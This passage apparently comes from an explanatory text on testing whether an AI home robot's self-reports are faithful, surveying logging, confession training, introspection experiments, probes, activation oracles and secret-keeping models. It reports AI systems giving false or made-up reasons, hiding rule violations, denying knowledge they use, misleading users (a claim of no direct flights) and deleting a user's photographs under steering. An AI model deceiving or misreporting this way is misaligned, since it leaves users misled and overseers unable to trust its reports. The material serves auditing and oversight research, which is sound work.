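This kind of robot's log is likely to record the real causes of its behaviour, because the robot follows explicit rules and the log stores the conditions that trigger them. If the rule "wait in the hall after a request for quiet" fired, the log would show it. A robot controlled by a neural network from camera images has no such conditions to record, so any causes it logged would need a counterfactual test. Developers must also decide in advance which events to log. If they left out blocked doors, the chair could never appear in an explanation.

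One published example shows that a logged explanation can still be wrong. The robot stopped because it classified the path as unsafe. The log gave the cause as three people in view, but the stored description of an unsafe path referred to "more than four persons". When asked about this, the robot replied that there were three people, "exceeding the safety threshold". The language model had combined two incompatible statements into one fluent sentence. A checker should ask for the log entry as well as the explanation, and the entry should ideally come from an event recorder that the language model can't edit.

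Thirty people rated this explanation and two others, generally giving high scores for content and clarity. The ratings measure how good the explanations seemed, but not whether the reasons were faithful, because participants judged questions and answers and didn't compare the robot's behaviour under different conditions.

Other research on robots suggests that trust is a poor guide. In *A Tale of Two Explanations* (2019), Edmonds and colleagues at UCLA taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot used one model for the order of the steps and another for the forces on its gripper. People saw different kinds of explanation as they watched the robot, then rated how much they trusted it. Detailed live displays of its decisions increased trust more than a written summary did. But the explanations that increased trust most didn't necessarily come from the parts of the system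 that contributed most to its success. A family might be most convinced by an explanation of a part that had little to do with what the robot did.

### Error, habit or deception

If line 6 is false, the family will want to know why the robot gave that reason. It may be an honest error, in which the language model guessed because it had no information about the chair. To check, a developer can give the model the planner's log and ask again. If the new answer includes the chair, missing information probably caused the error.

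The robot could also say "because you asked" as a result of its training. Developers often train models on people's preferences, and people tend to like considerate reasons, so the robot might give this reason whether or not anyone had asked, even with the correct log available. Trials in which nobody makes a request would show whether it does.

One false reason isn't enough to suspect a robot of deliberate misreporting. To establish that, a checker would have to show that the model had the correct cause, gave a different one, and did so selectively, for example only when the truth would get the robot switched off. The Astra tests show that a model can conceal things when told to, but not that a home robot would do so on its own.

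#### Training a model to confess

Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct can teach it to hide its intentions while the misconduct continues. OpenAI researchers tried a different approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After a model answers, they ask it for a *confession*, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. During training, they reward the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule.

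They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke a rule and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it hid would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest.

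A confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, not what caused its behaviour. A robot could correctly confess that it failed to bring Ben his glasses and still give the wrong reason. It also can't confess to a mistake it has no information about. The experiments used text tasks, so they don't show how well a robot would report on its physical actions.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) deals with causes more directly. Its method trains a model to write reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one example, the model had followed a user's opinion without mentioning it. After training, its reasoning stated that it was deferring to the user. A robot trained this way might be more likely to mention the chair, but someone would still have to test this by moving the chair.

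### Line 7

If the robot says "I will not share this outside the household," the family can check that only against what the robot does later, what its software has permission to do and where its data goes.

A model can state a principle and then break it in the next case. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations also improved prediction least on ethical dilemmas, by an average of 6%.

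A robot's promise may not last until the next conversation, because the language model may have no record of it unless the software stores it as a rule. The family can test this by starting a new session and asking the robot to send a harmless, invented note to a friend outside the home. If the robot sends it, it has broken the promise. A refusal shows only how the robot responds to that request, since a separate program could still be uploading data in the background.

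They also need to settle what "outside the household" means. If the language model runs on the manufacturer's servers, the robot may have sent the family's notes there to write line 7. A quick check is to disconnect the home's internet and ask for the list again. If the robot can't answer, it probably depends on an outside service. If it can, it may still use an outside service when connected, because it may have switched to a smaller model on board.

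The home's router can often log when the robot sends data, how much and to which addresses. Encryption usually hides the content, but the family can compare an hour of conversation near the robot with an hour of silence. If the robot regularly uploads far more after conversation, it is probably sending something derived from it. If the amounts are the same, the robot could be saving the data to send overnight, so the family should keep the log running for several days.

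Limiting the robot's access protects the family better than relying on its promise. They can disconnect email accounts and cloud storage that the robot doesn't need, and ask the manufacturer which of its own services receive data. They can also set the router to block the robot's internet access. As long as the block works and the robot has no mobile connection of its own, it can't send the notes out over the internet, but it may lose software updates and some features.

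## Testing whether a model can report its own internal state

Line 8 on the invented robot's list reads "I am unsure whether Sunday's visitor was Clara." A recording could show who came, but not whether the robot was unsure or whether any doubt led it to write the line.

The evidence comes from language models, some of which also accept images as input. None of it comes from home robots. In most of the experiments, researchers deliberately change a model's activations and check whether its answers change too.

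### Four criteria

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets out four conditions for a self-description to count as introspection. They appear in Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and would apply to line 8 as follows:

| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to line 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | The match with Clara really was doubtful |
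| Grounding | The state causes the description | A clear match would have changed the wording |
| Internality | The cause runs inside the model, not through text it has already written | The model didn't pick up the doubt from its own earlier remark about "a woman who may be Clara" |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers its state before putting it into words | Its activations represented the doubt before the sentence began |

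The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become likely. The answer would be true, but the model wouldn't have recognized anything about itself until it finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because saying "love" wouldn't answer that question. This gives only indirect evidence, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated the fourth criterion.

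A family needs line 8 to meet all four criteria only if the line is supposed to report the language model's own uncertainty. If the robot's recognition software writes "match uncertain" into the text that the language model reads, the model can copy that into its summary. Line 8 would then be grounded in the recognition software's state, and the language model would not have to introspect.

### Concept injection

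To test for introspection, a researcher needs to know what is in the model's activations. In *concept injection*, the researcher puts it there:

1. **Derive a direction.** The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, or processing stage, just before it answers. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a list of numbers, **v**, that represents bread.
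2. **Add it.** As the model reads a question and writes its answer, a program changes the activations at that layer from **h** to **h** + α**v**, where α is the strength of the injection.
3. **Ask.** The prompt explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. **Compare.** The researcher repeats the question without an injection and counts false alarms.

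Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept. If the model mentioned the concept first, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The commercially released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Anthropic's newer models may do better.

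The 20% figure depends heavily on the settings. Success peaked with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. Weak injections usually went undetected, and strong ones took over the answer. After a strong injection of "dust", the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one. An injection can affect the answer even when the model reports none. In one trial with "ocean", the model reported no injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm.

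The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. A family would probably ask its robot a similarly open question.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a model's reports of its past intentions. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. It was more likely to claim the word as its own if they also added the "bread" direction to its activations from before the word appeared. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, as a grounded report should, but the reasons it gave in the published examples were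 made up.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple".

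Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, then guess the content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour. Similarly, when a robot says "I am unsure whether it was Clara", the "I am unsure" could reflect a real irregularity in its processing, while "whether it was Clara" is only a guess about the cause.

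Injections also led to absurd claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain all of its reports at that setting. At many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to report its own.

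### Models that can see

The test closest to a robot with a camera is in *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which used six models that take pictures as well as text. Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts clearly more often when asked about injections than when asked for the first word that came to mind. Shown a plain grey picture, it identified the concept without also claiming to see it in 34.7% of trials, and it gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

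The figure fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object, and was similarly low with real photographs. A home robot almost always has some object in view, so the results with the grey picture are probably too optimistic for it.

Gemma also confused injected concepts with things it saw. When the researchers added a concept at the positions that carry the picture, the model often reported it as a visible object and almost never as an injected thought. In captions of ordinary photos, the injection made it mention an absent object 87% of the time, compared with 0% without the injection. If a robot's model behaved similarly, a strong expectation that Clara visits on Sundays might lead the robot to report that it had seen her. This is speculative, because the researchers leave open whether ordinary mistakes arise this way.

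Small changes to the prompt could undo even the good result. When the prompt asked about the injection before asking what was in the picture, correct reports fell to zero. With another wording, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of object pictures when nobody had injected anything. For example, when shown an apple, it reported the thought "temptation".

### Stated and actual decision weights

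An injected concept is an artificial state. In Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the researchers instead trained models to have preferences and asked what those preferences were. The models learned to choose for 100 characters, for example which of two washing machines Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had five hidden weights *p*ᵢ, one for each attribute, such as noise or price, and preferred the option with the higher score

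U(x) = Σ *p*ᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the option's value for an attribute and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range. The training data showed the choices but never the weights.

The researchers inferred the weights a model was using from its choices, then asked it to state them in a separate conversation. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82. However, the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones it was using. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

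Even an accurate report may have a different cause from the choices it describes. To look for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-ons. Both add-ons in each pair led to good choices, but only one led to accurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of estimates on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the add-ons that led to accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

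The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the add-on on the other task. The versions with accurate reports needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect. This is evidence that the reports are grounded, and it doesn't require anyone to understand them.

The similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method isn't reliable for judging a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an add-on with accurate reports but a low score may be right for unconnected reasons, in which case its reports would be ungrounded. They tested simple preferences with five weights and don't know whether the method would work for more complicated states.

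### What a self-rating measures

When Szeider's models rated their strain lower after using a soothing tool, nobody could tell whether their internal state had changed. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' ratings with their activations. They had eight open models hold 100 conversations each and asked them at every turn to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, measured the same four qualities before and after each question.

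The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question. In the cases where the two were clearly related, the earlier reading explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after the question. Asking the question typically shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking how long the previous reply had been.

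Pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction changed its average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the activations did influence the answer. But of the four probes, the one for the quality being rated was the most closely related to the rating in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and quality. A model asked how focused it is may therefore give a number that depends more on how interested it is.

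The study didn't cover confidence about faces. Still, if someone asks the robot on Wednesday how sure it was that it recognized a visitor on Sunday, the answer may reflect a state that the question produced. Having the recognition software save its confidence score at the time of the visit would be safer.

### A state that models don't report

A state can also affect what a model does without appearing in its self-reports. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested this with a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The experiment doesn't require a model to feel anything. Ferrara added the direction while Llama and Qwen models did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed, offering pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing as answers.

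Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, including those with an add-on trained to stop the model from denying that it has feelings. For the smaller models, Ferrara also tested what they could infer from their own altered answers after removing the direction. In 106 of 108 conditions with pain, sadness or fear, restoring the direction never led to a correct report that the models had not also made from those answers alone.

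The state was still present when the models answered, since a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. The direction also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16–29% with the sadness direction. After training on examples, the smaller models reported the injected state correctly on every new task, so they could give the right answer.

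Leaving the direction on during the question made little difference at about the strength used in earlier research, with models naming pain at most 1.9% of the time. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but it also named pain 38.3% of the time when judging a neutral passage by someone else under the same conditions. The injection had affected its judgement of emotion in general, so its reports about itself were not evidence of introspection. Fear and sadness did leave some trace in a few models' reports about themselves.

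### Why these results don't contradict one another

Activations can influence a model's choices without influencing what it says about itself, and whether they do both seems to depend partly on training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that before Gemma-3-27B was trained to be an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection into its activations about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

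The study traces detection to a chain of features inside the network. By default, some features in later layers make the answer "no" more likely. An unusual pattern activates features in earlier layers, which suppress those later features.

Assistant training can also suppress reports. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Changing the prompt can also raise detection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

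A trained habit of denial can't fully explain the failure to report, because Qwen still didn't name pain with Ferrara's add-on meant to remove that habit. Where the information is in the network may also matter. In Atkinson and colleagues' model, the learned preferences moved to earlier layers as its reports became accurate, perhaps where the parts that produce reports could use them. Training only the first 10 to 20 of another model's 40 layers also made its reports more accurate.

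The studies also measure different things. Lindsey counts the trials in which a model names a concept before its own text could reveal it. Ferrara subtracts whatever the text reveals, and Martorell and Bianchi look for a relationship across thousands of ratings. Claude's 20% and Qwen's zero come from different models, states and controls, so neither figure predicts how often a robot's "I am unsure" reflects its internal state.

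### The role-play objection

Sceptics think models' descriptions of themselves are more simply explained as imitation of their training text. People often write about their doubts and feelings, and tell stories in which robots describe theirs. A model trained on this can produce a convincing "I am unsure" without any access to its own state. Lindsey accepts that training data shows models how to act like introspective agents.

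Some apparent introspection turns out to be something simpler. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared small models' answers about injected thoughts with their answers to questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" An injection pushed both towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that models detect an anomaly without recognizing that it is in their own state, and cites evidence that they can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input.

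Experiments with causal controls answer part of the objection. In Lindsey's main test, the prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't use human text about introspection to distinguish the two. The injections also didn't make Claude answer yes more often to unrelated questions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three open models could identify which of ten positions in a text had a concept injected. All did better than the 10% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was low when the concept's word was put in the text without an injection, so they weren't just looking for the word.

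These results show that some reports depend on internal states, but not whether a particular report does. A model's answer could reflect its internal state in one conversation and a role it is playing in the next. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma began to give false reports when the prompt was a story or a dialogue between named characters. Developers who give a home robot a name and a personality should test its reports with that personality in place.

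### Whether the face score reaches the language model

Everything so far concerns states inside a language model, but a robot's uncertainty about a face may arise in a separate recognition program. That program measures the distance between the visitor's face and the stored template, and this measurement can be lost before the robot answers, as with EgoMem's face rule and ARMAR-7's answer templates.

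If the language model receives only "Clara was in the living room", its activations don't depend on the distance, so even perfect introspection couldn't recover it. The score may also reach the robot's memory but be lost when a model condenses Sunday's records into a note. If one network processes the picture and writes the answer, its activations could contain the doubt, but Gemma's results give little reason to trust the network's report of them.

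The most direct solution is to save the score with the name and give both to the language model as text. A developer can then test whether line 8 is grounded by replaying the visit with only the score changed. If the robot says it is unsure in 2 of 20 replays with a clear match and 18 of 20 with a borderline one, its wording depends on the score. If the counts are 18 and 19, "I am unsure" is probably a stock phrase.

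Without a developer's help, the family can ask the robot who Anna is while she stands in front of it in daylight. If it usually gives an uncertain answer about her too, its uncertainty about Clara means very little.

### Calibration

A grounded statement of confidence can still be too high or too low. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the robot is right, so of 50 identifications stated at 80% confidence, 40 should be right. To check this, the family writes down who was really there, groups the robot's identifications by stated confidence and counts the correct ones. Here is an invented example, with intervals calculated by Wilson's method:

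| Stated confidence | Identifications | Expected to be right | Actually right | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 13 | 43–82% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 31 | 48–74% |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 89 | 81–94% |

This robot is overconfident when it reports 80% or 95% confidence, because both figures are above the intervals for its actual accuracy. When it reports 80%, it is right only 62% of the time. There is no sign of a problem at 60%, but 20 identifications are too few to rule one out. Even if the robot had been right in exactly 40 of the 50 identifications at 80%, the interval would be 67–89%.

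The family should count residents and visitors separately. The robot sees residents far more often and probably recognizes them more easily, so a combined table could look well calibrated even if the robot was badly overconfident about visitors.

A confidence figure can be calibrated without being useful. If a robot identifies 80% of people correctly and reports "80%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the family can't use the figure to tell which identifications are more likely to be wrong. The figure is also ungrounded, since it stays the same however close the match is. It would help the family to check whether the robot is right more often when it reports higher confidence.

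A face distance isn't a probability either, so a distance of 0.29 doesn't mean there is a 71% chance that the visitor is Clara. To convert distances into probabilities, a developer needs many matches with known answers, preferably from similar cameras and lighting. The probability also depends on who else visits, because the same distance is weaker evidence for Clara if her sister often visits.

Language models can be reasonably well calibrated on factual questions. Lindsey cites work in which larger models assigned suitable probabilities to multiple-choice answers and GPT-3 learned to express its confidence in words. Recognizing a visitor is a different task, so the robot needs a separate test for it.

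Line 8 has no percentage to check, but the family can count how often the robot is right when it says it is unsure. If it is right for 19 of 20 such visitors, "unsure" is far too cautious, but if it is right for only 10, the family should ask Clara whether she came.

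## Reading the internal state without asking the model

Line 5 on the invented robot's list is "I have recorded nothing about visitors." Clara can say whether she came on Sunday, but she can't say what the robot has kept about her. A developer who doubts line 5 can examine the activations of the robot's language model instead of asking the robot. Researchers have built several tools for this, but the experiments below all used language models without a robot attached.

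### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish visitors from residents:

1. **Collect labelled cases.** The model processes several hundred pictures of people, and a program saves the activations at one layer for each picture. The developer labels each case "visitor" or "resident".
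2. **Fit the probe.** Software searches for weights that turn the activations into the right labels.
3. **Test it on new cases.** The developer counts how often the probe is right about pictures that played no part in its training.
4. **Test it on control labels.** The developer tosses a coin for each person, labels all of that person's pictures "heads" or "tails", and trains and tests a second probe on these meaningless labels.

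The probe calculates

p = σ(**w**·**h** + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the person is a visitor. Take a toy model with only three activations, and a probe with weights (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and b = −1. For a picture that produces the activations (0.9, −0.4, 1.2), the sum is 1.35 − 0.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.35, and p is about 0.79. For one that produces (0.1, 0.6, −0.3), the sum is −0.85 and p is about 0.30. The probe would call the first person a visitor and the second a resident.

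Real models have thousands of activations per layer, so a probe can easily have more weights than training cases. When it does, some set of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels were chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on the training cases is then no evidence that the activations encode what the labels describe.

If the second probe, trained on the control labels "heads" and "tails", gets 90% of new pictures right, it must have memorized which label goes with each face, since the labels have no other meaning. A 95% score for "visitor" would then be weak evidence that the model represents visitors as a group. Testing the "visitor" probe on people it has never seen would be a better check.

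### A dashboard of what a chatbot infers about its user

The best-known use of probes to read what a model infers about a person is TalkTuner, a prototype chatbot described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). A panel beside the conversation shows the model's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updates as the user types. Users can also change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answer changes.

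The team, which included Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model anyone can download. They couldn't find conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, such as a man or an adolescent. To read the model's estimate of a user, their software added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) after the user's last message and probed the activations at the end of those words.

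As Martorell and Bianchi found with self-ratings, a question can change the state it asks about. The added sentence might likewise have caused the model to form an estimate it wouldn't otherwise have made. But the researchers also trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added, and these were nearly as accurate:

| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
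|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the added sentence | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy on the user's message alone | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Answers changed as intended, probes with the added sentence | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Answers changed as intended, probes on the message alone | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The accuracy figures come from conversations that the probes hadn't trained on. This was essential because each probe had 5,120 weights and at most 3,600 training conversations. But language models also wrote the test conversations, and a model told to make a conversation reflect that the user is male may rely on stereotypes that are easy to detect.

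#### Changing the estimate

The lower half of the table shows the results of changing the estimate. The researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question, for example one with the model pushed towards "female" and one towards "male", and asked GPT-4 which was which. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

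A user would never notice some of the changes. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights, but with its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The more accurate probes were less effective at changing the answers, so the direction that best predicts a property is not necessarily the one that most influences the model's behaviour.

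#### Real users

Nineteen people then used the chatbot to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 people had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which the dashboard treats as a single age group. A panel that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time, so the study doesn't show that the probes can tell real users apart.

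A reading of the model's internal state can be wrong about a person and still be informative. One man never mentioned his gender and kept getting suggestions for dresses. The panel showed that the model was treating him as a woman, which explained the suggestions. When he set his status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants found that they got longer or more detailed answers with the gender set to male.

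Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7 on average), although five found them uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. A family might have the same mixed feelings about a robot that displayed a guess about each member's income.

TalkTuner could display only the four attributes that its makers had chosen in advance and collected labelled data for. Researchers have since looked for more flexible tools, including ones that describe a model's beliefs about its user in ordinary language.

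### Decoders that answer in words

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine. They write a prompt that contains some placeholder characters and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle reads each placeholder, a program adds an activation vector **v** from the original model to the oracle's own activations **h**:

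**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the program rescales **v** to the length of **h** before adding it. The oracle then generates an answer as usual.

It learns to do this from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about the hidden instructions a chatbot was following, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. Nobody has to label this last kind, so the supply is almost unlimited.

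One test comes close to what a family would want to know. The researchers trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. They then gave a model only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about her. The sentence contained none of the facts, so the oracle had to get them from the model's activations. It answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained oracle answered about 5% correctly.

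The models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly. If a model will answer, asking it can be far more effective than decoding its activations.

Oracles also make things up. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer even when it has little information to base it on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes improved training that made the answers more specific, but reports that the oracle still frequently invents details.

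Even a correct answer from an oracle may be less informative than it looks, because activations carry traces of the text the model has just read, and the oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. If the robot's software had just given the language model a note about Clara, an oracle that mentioned Clara might only be repeating the note. A developer should read the model's input before decoding its activations.

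### Models trained to keep a secret

To find out whether these tools can uncover something a model conceals, researchers need a model with a known secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One follows an encoded instruction hidden in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what the instruction is.
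- One answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

The third is the closest to line 5, because the model uses information about a person that it denies having. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and used various tools to try to guess each secret.

Two of the most successful methods needed no access to activations. In one, the auditor started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. In the other, the auditor had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where the training to keep quiet seemed to have less effect. These methods uncovered the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

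Tools that read activations also generally improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. One of them, the *logit lens*, treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they would make most likely. Cywiński and colleagues also ran the tools on the original models, before the secret training. Those results didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the hidden instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came mainly from the secret knowledge.

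Karvonen and colleagues later tried their oracle on the same kinds of secret. It recovered the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool that reads activations, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. Starting the model's answer for it still recovered the hidden instruction much more often than the oracle did.

Asking the oracle several times can make it more reliable. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers about each secret word and kept only the words for which at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed this filter. Out of 100 cases, the filter would keep about 18 right answers and one wrong one, and discard about 28 right answers. An oracle used like this would give fairly good evidence when its answers agree, but almost none otherwise.

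The activation tools were also handicapped because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the secret may be absent from its activations during the refusal. Likewise, when a robot says "I have recorded nothing about visitors", its activations may contain nothing about Clara even if its store does. It would be better to read them while the robot is using information about her, such as when it greets her at the door.

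### What a model can put into words

A discovery published in July 2026 may help to explain why models can report some of their internal states but not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it is ready to talk about. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the last layer at that point in the text and later, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, **J**. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are then

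scores = **W** · **J** · **h**

where **h** is the list of activations and **W** is the model's own table for turning its last layer into word scores. Unlike a probe, this method, the *Jacobian lens*, needs no labelled examples. The words with the highest scores are those the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts the model could talk about if the occasion arose, even if it says nothing about them in this conversation.

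The words often appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The *J-space* is the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions can describe. It typically holds about 25 active word directions at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split its representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, about 6–7%, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared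 with 5% when they swapped the rest.

Information outside the J-space can still affect behaviour. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65".

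The question had brought the information into a form the model could report. This suggests that a robot could say "I'm not aware of anything about visitors" and be correctly reporting what is in its J-space, while other information about visitors still affects how it moves around them. A specific question might bring out some of that information. Information held outside the J-space could also explain why Ferrara's models failed to name a state that a probe could easily detect, although that experiment didn't test this explanation.

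The researchers tested only Anthropic's Claude models. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the work with Anthropic before publication, and according to their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the report changed partly in response to their queries. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and line 5 does not depend on whether they do.

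The lens has two limitations that would matter in a home. It covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary stores as a single unit, so an unusual surname might not show up. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. If "Clara", "Sunday" and "visitor" all appear, the model might represent Clara as Sunday's visitor or as someone who asked about Sunday's visitor.

### Decodable, known and used

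We need separate evidence to show that a probe can find information in a model, that the model knows it, and that the model acts on it. Information is *decodable* if some tool can recover it from the activations. To say that a model *knows* something, we would want to see it draw on the information in more than one task. The information is *used* in a particular task if the model would have behaved differently without it.

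Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages and used the lens to read the name of the language. "Spanish" appeared whether the model was naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it, or continuing the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have used other information about the language to do so, and a checker who saw only "Spanish" in the lens would have misjudged what was guiding the text.

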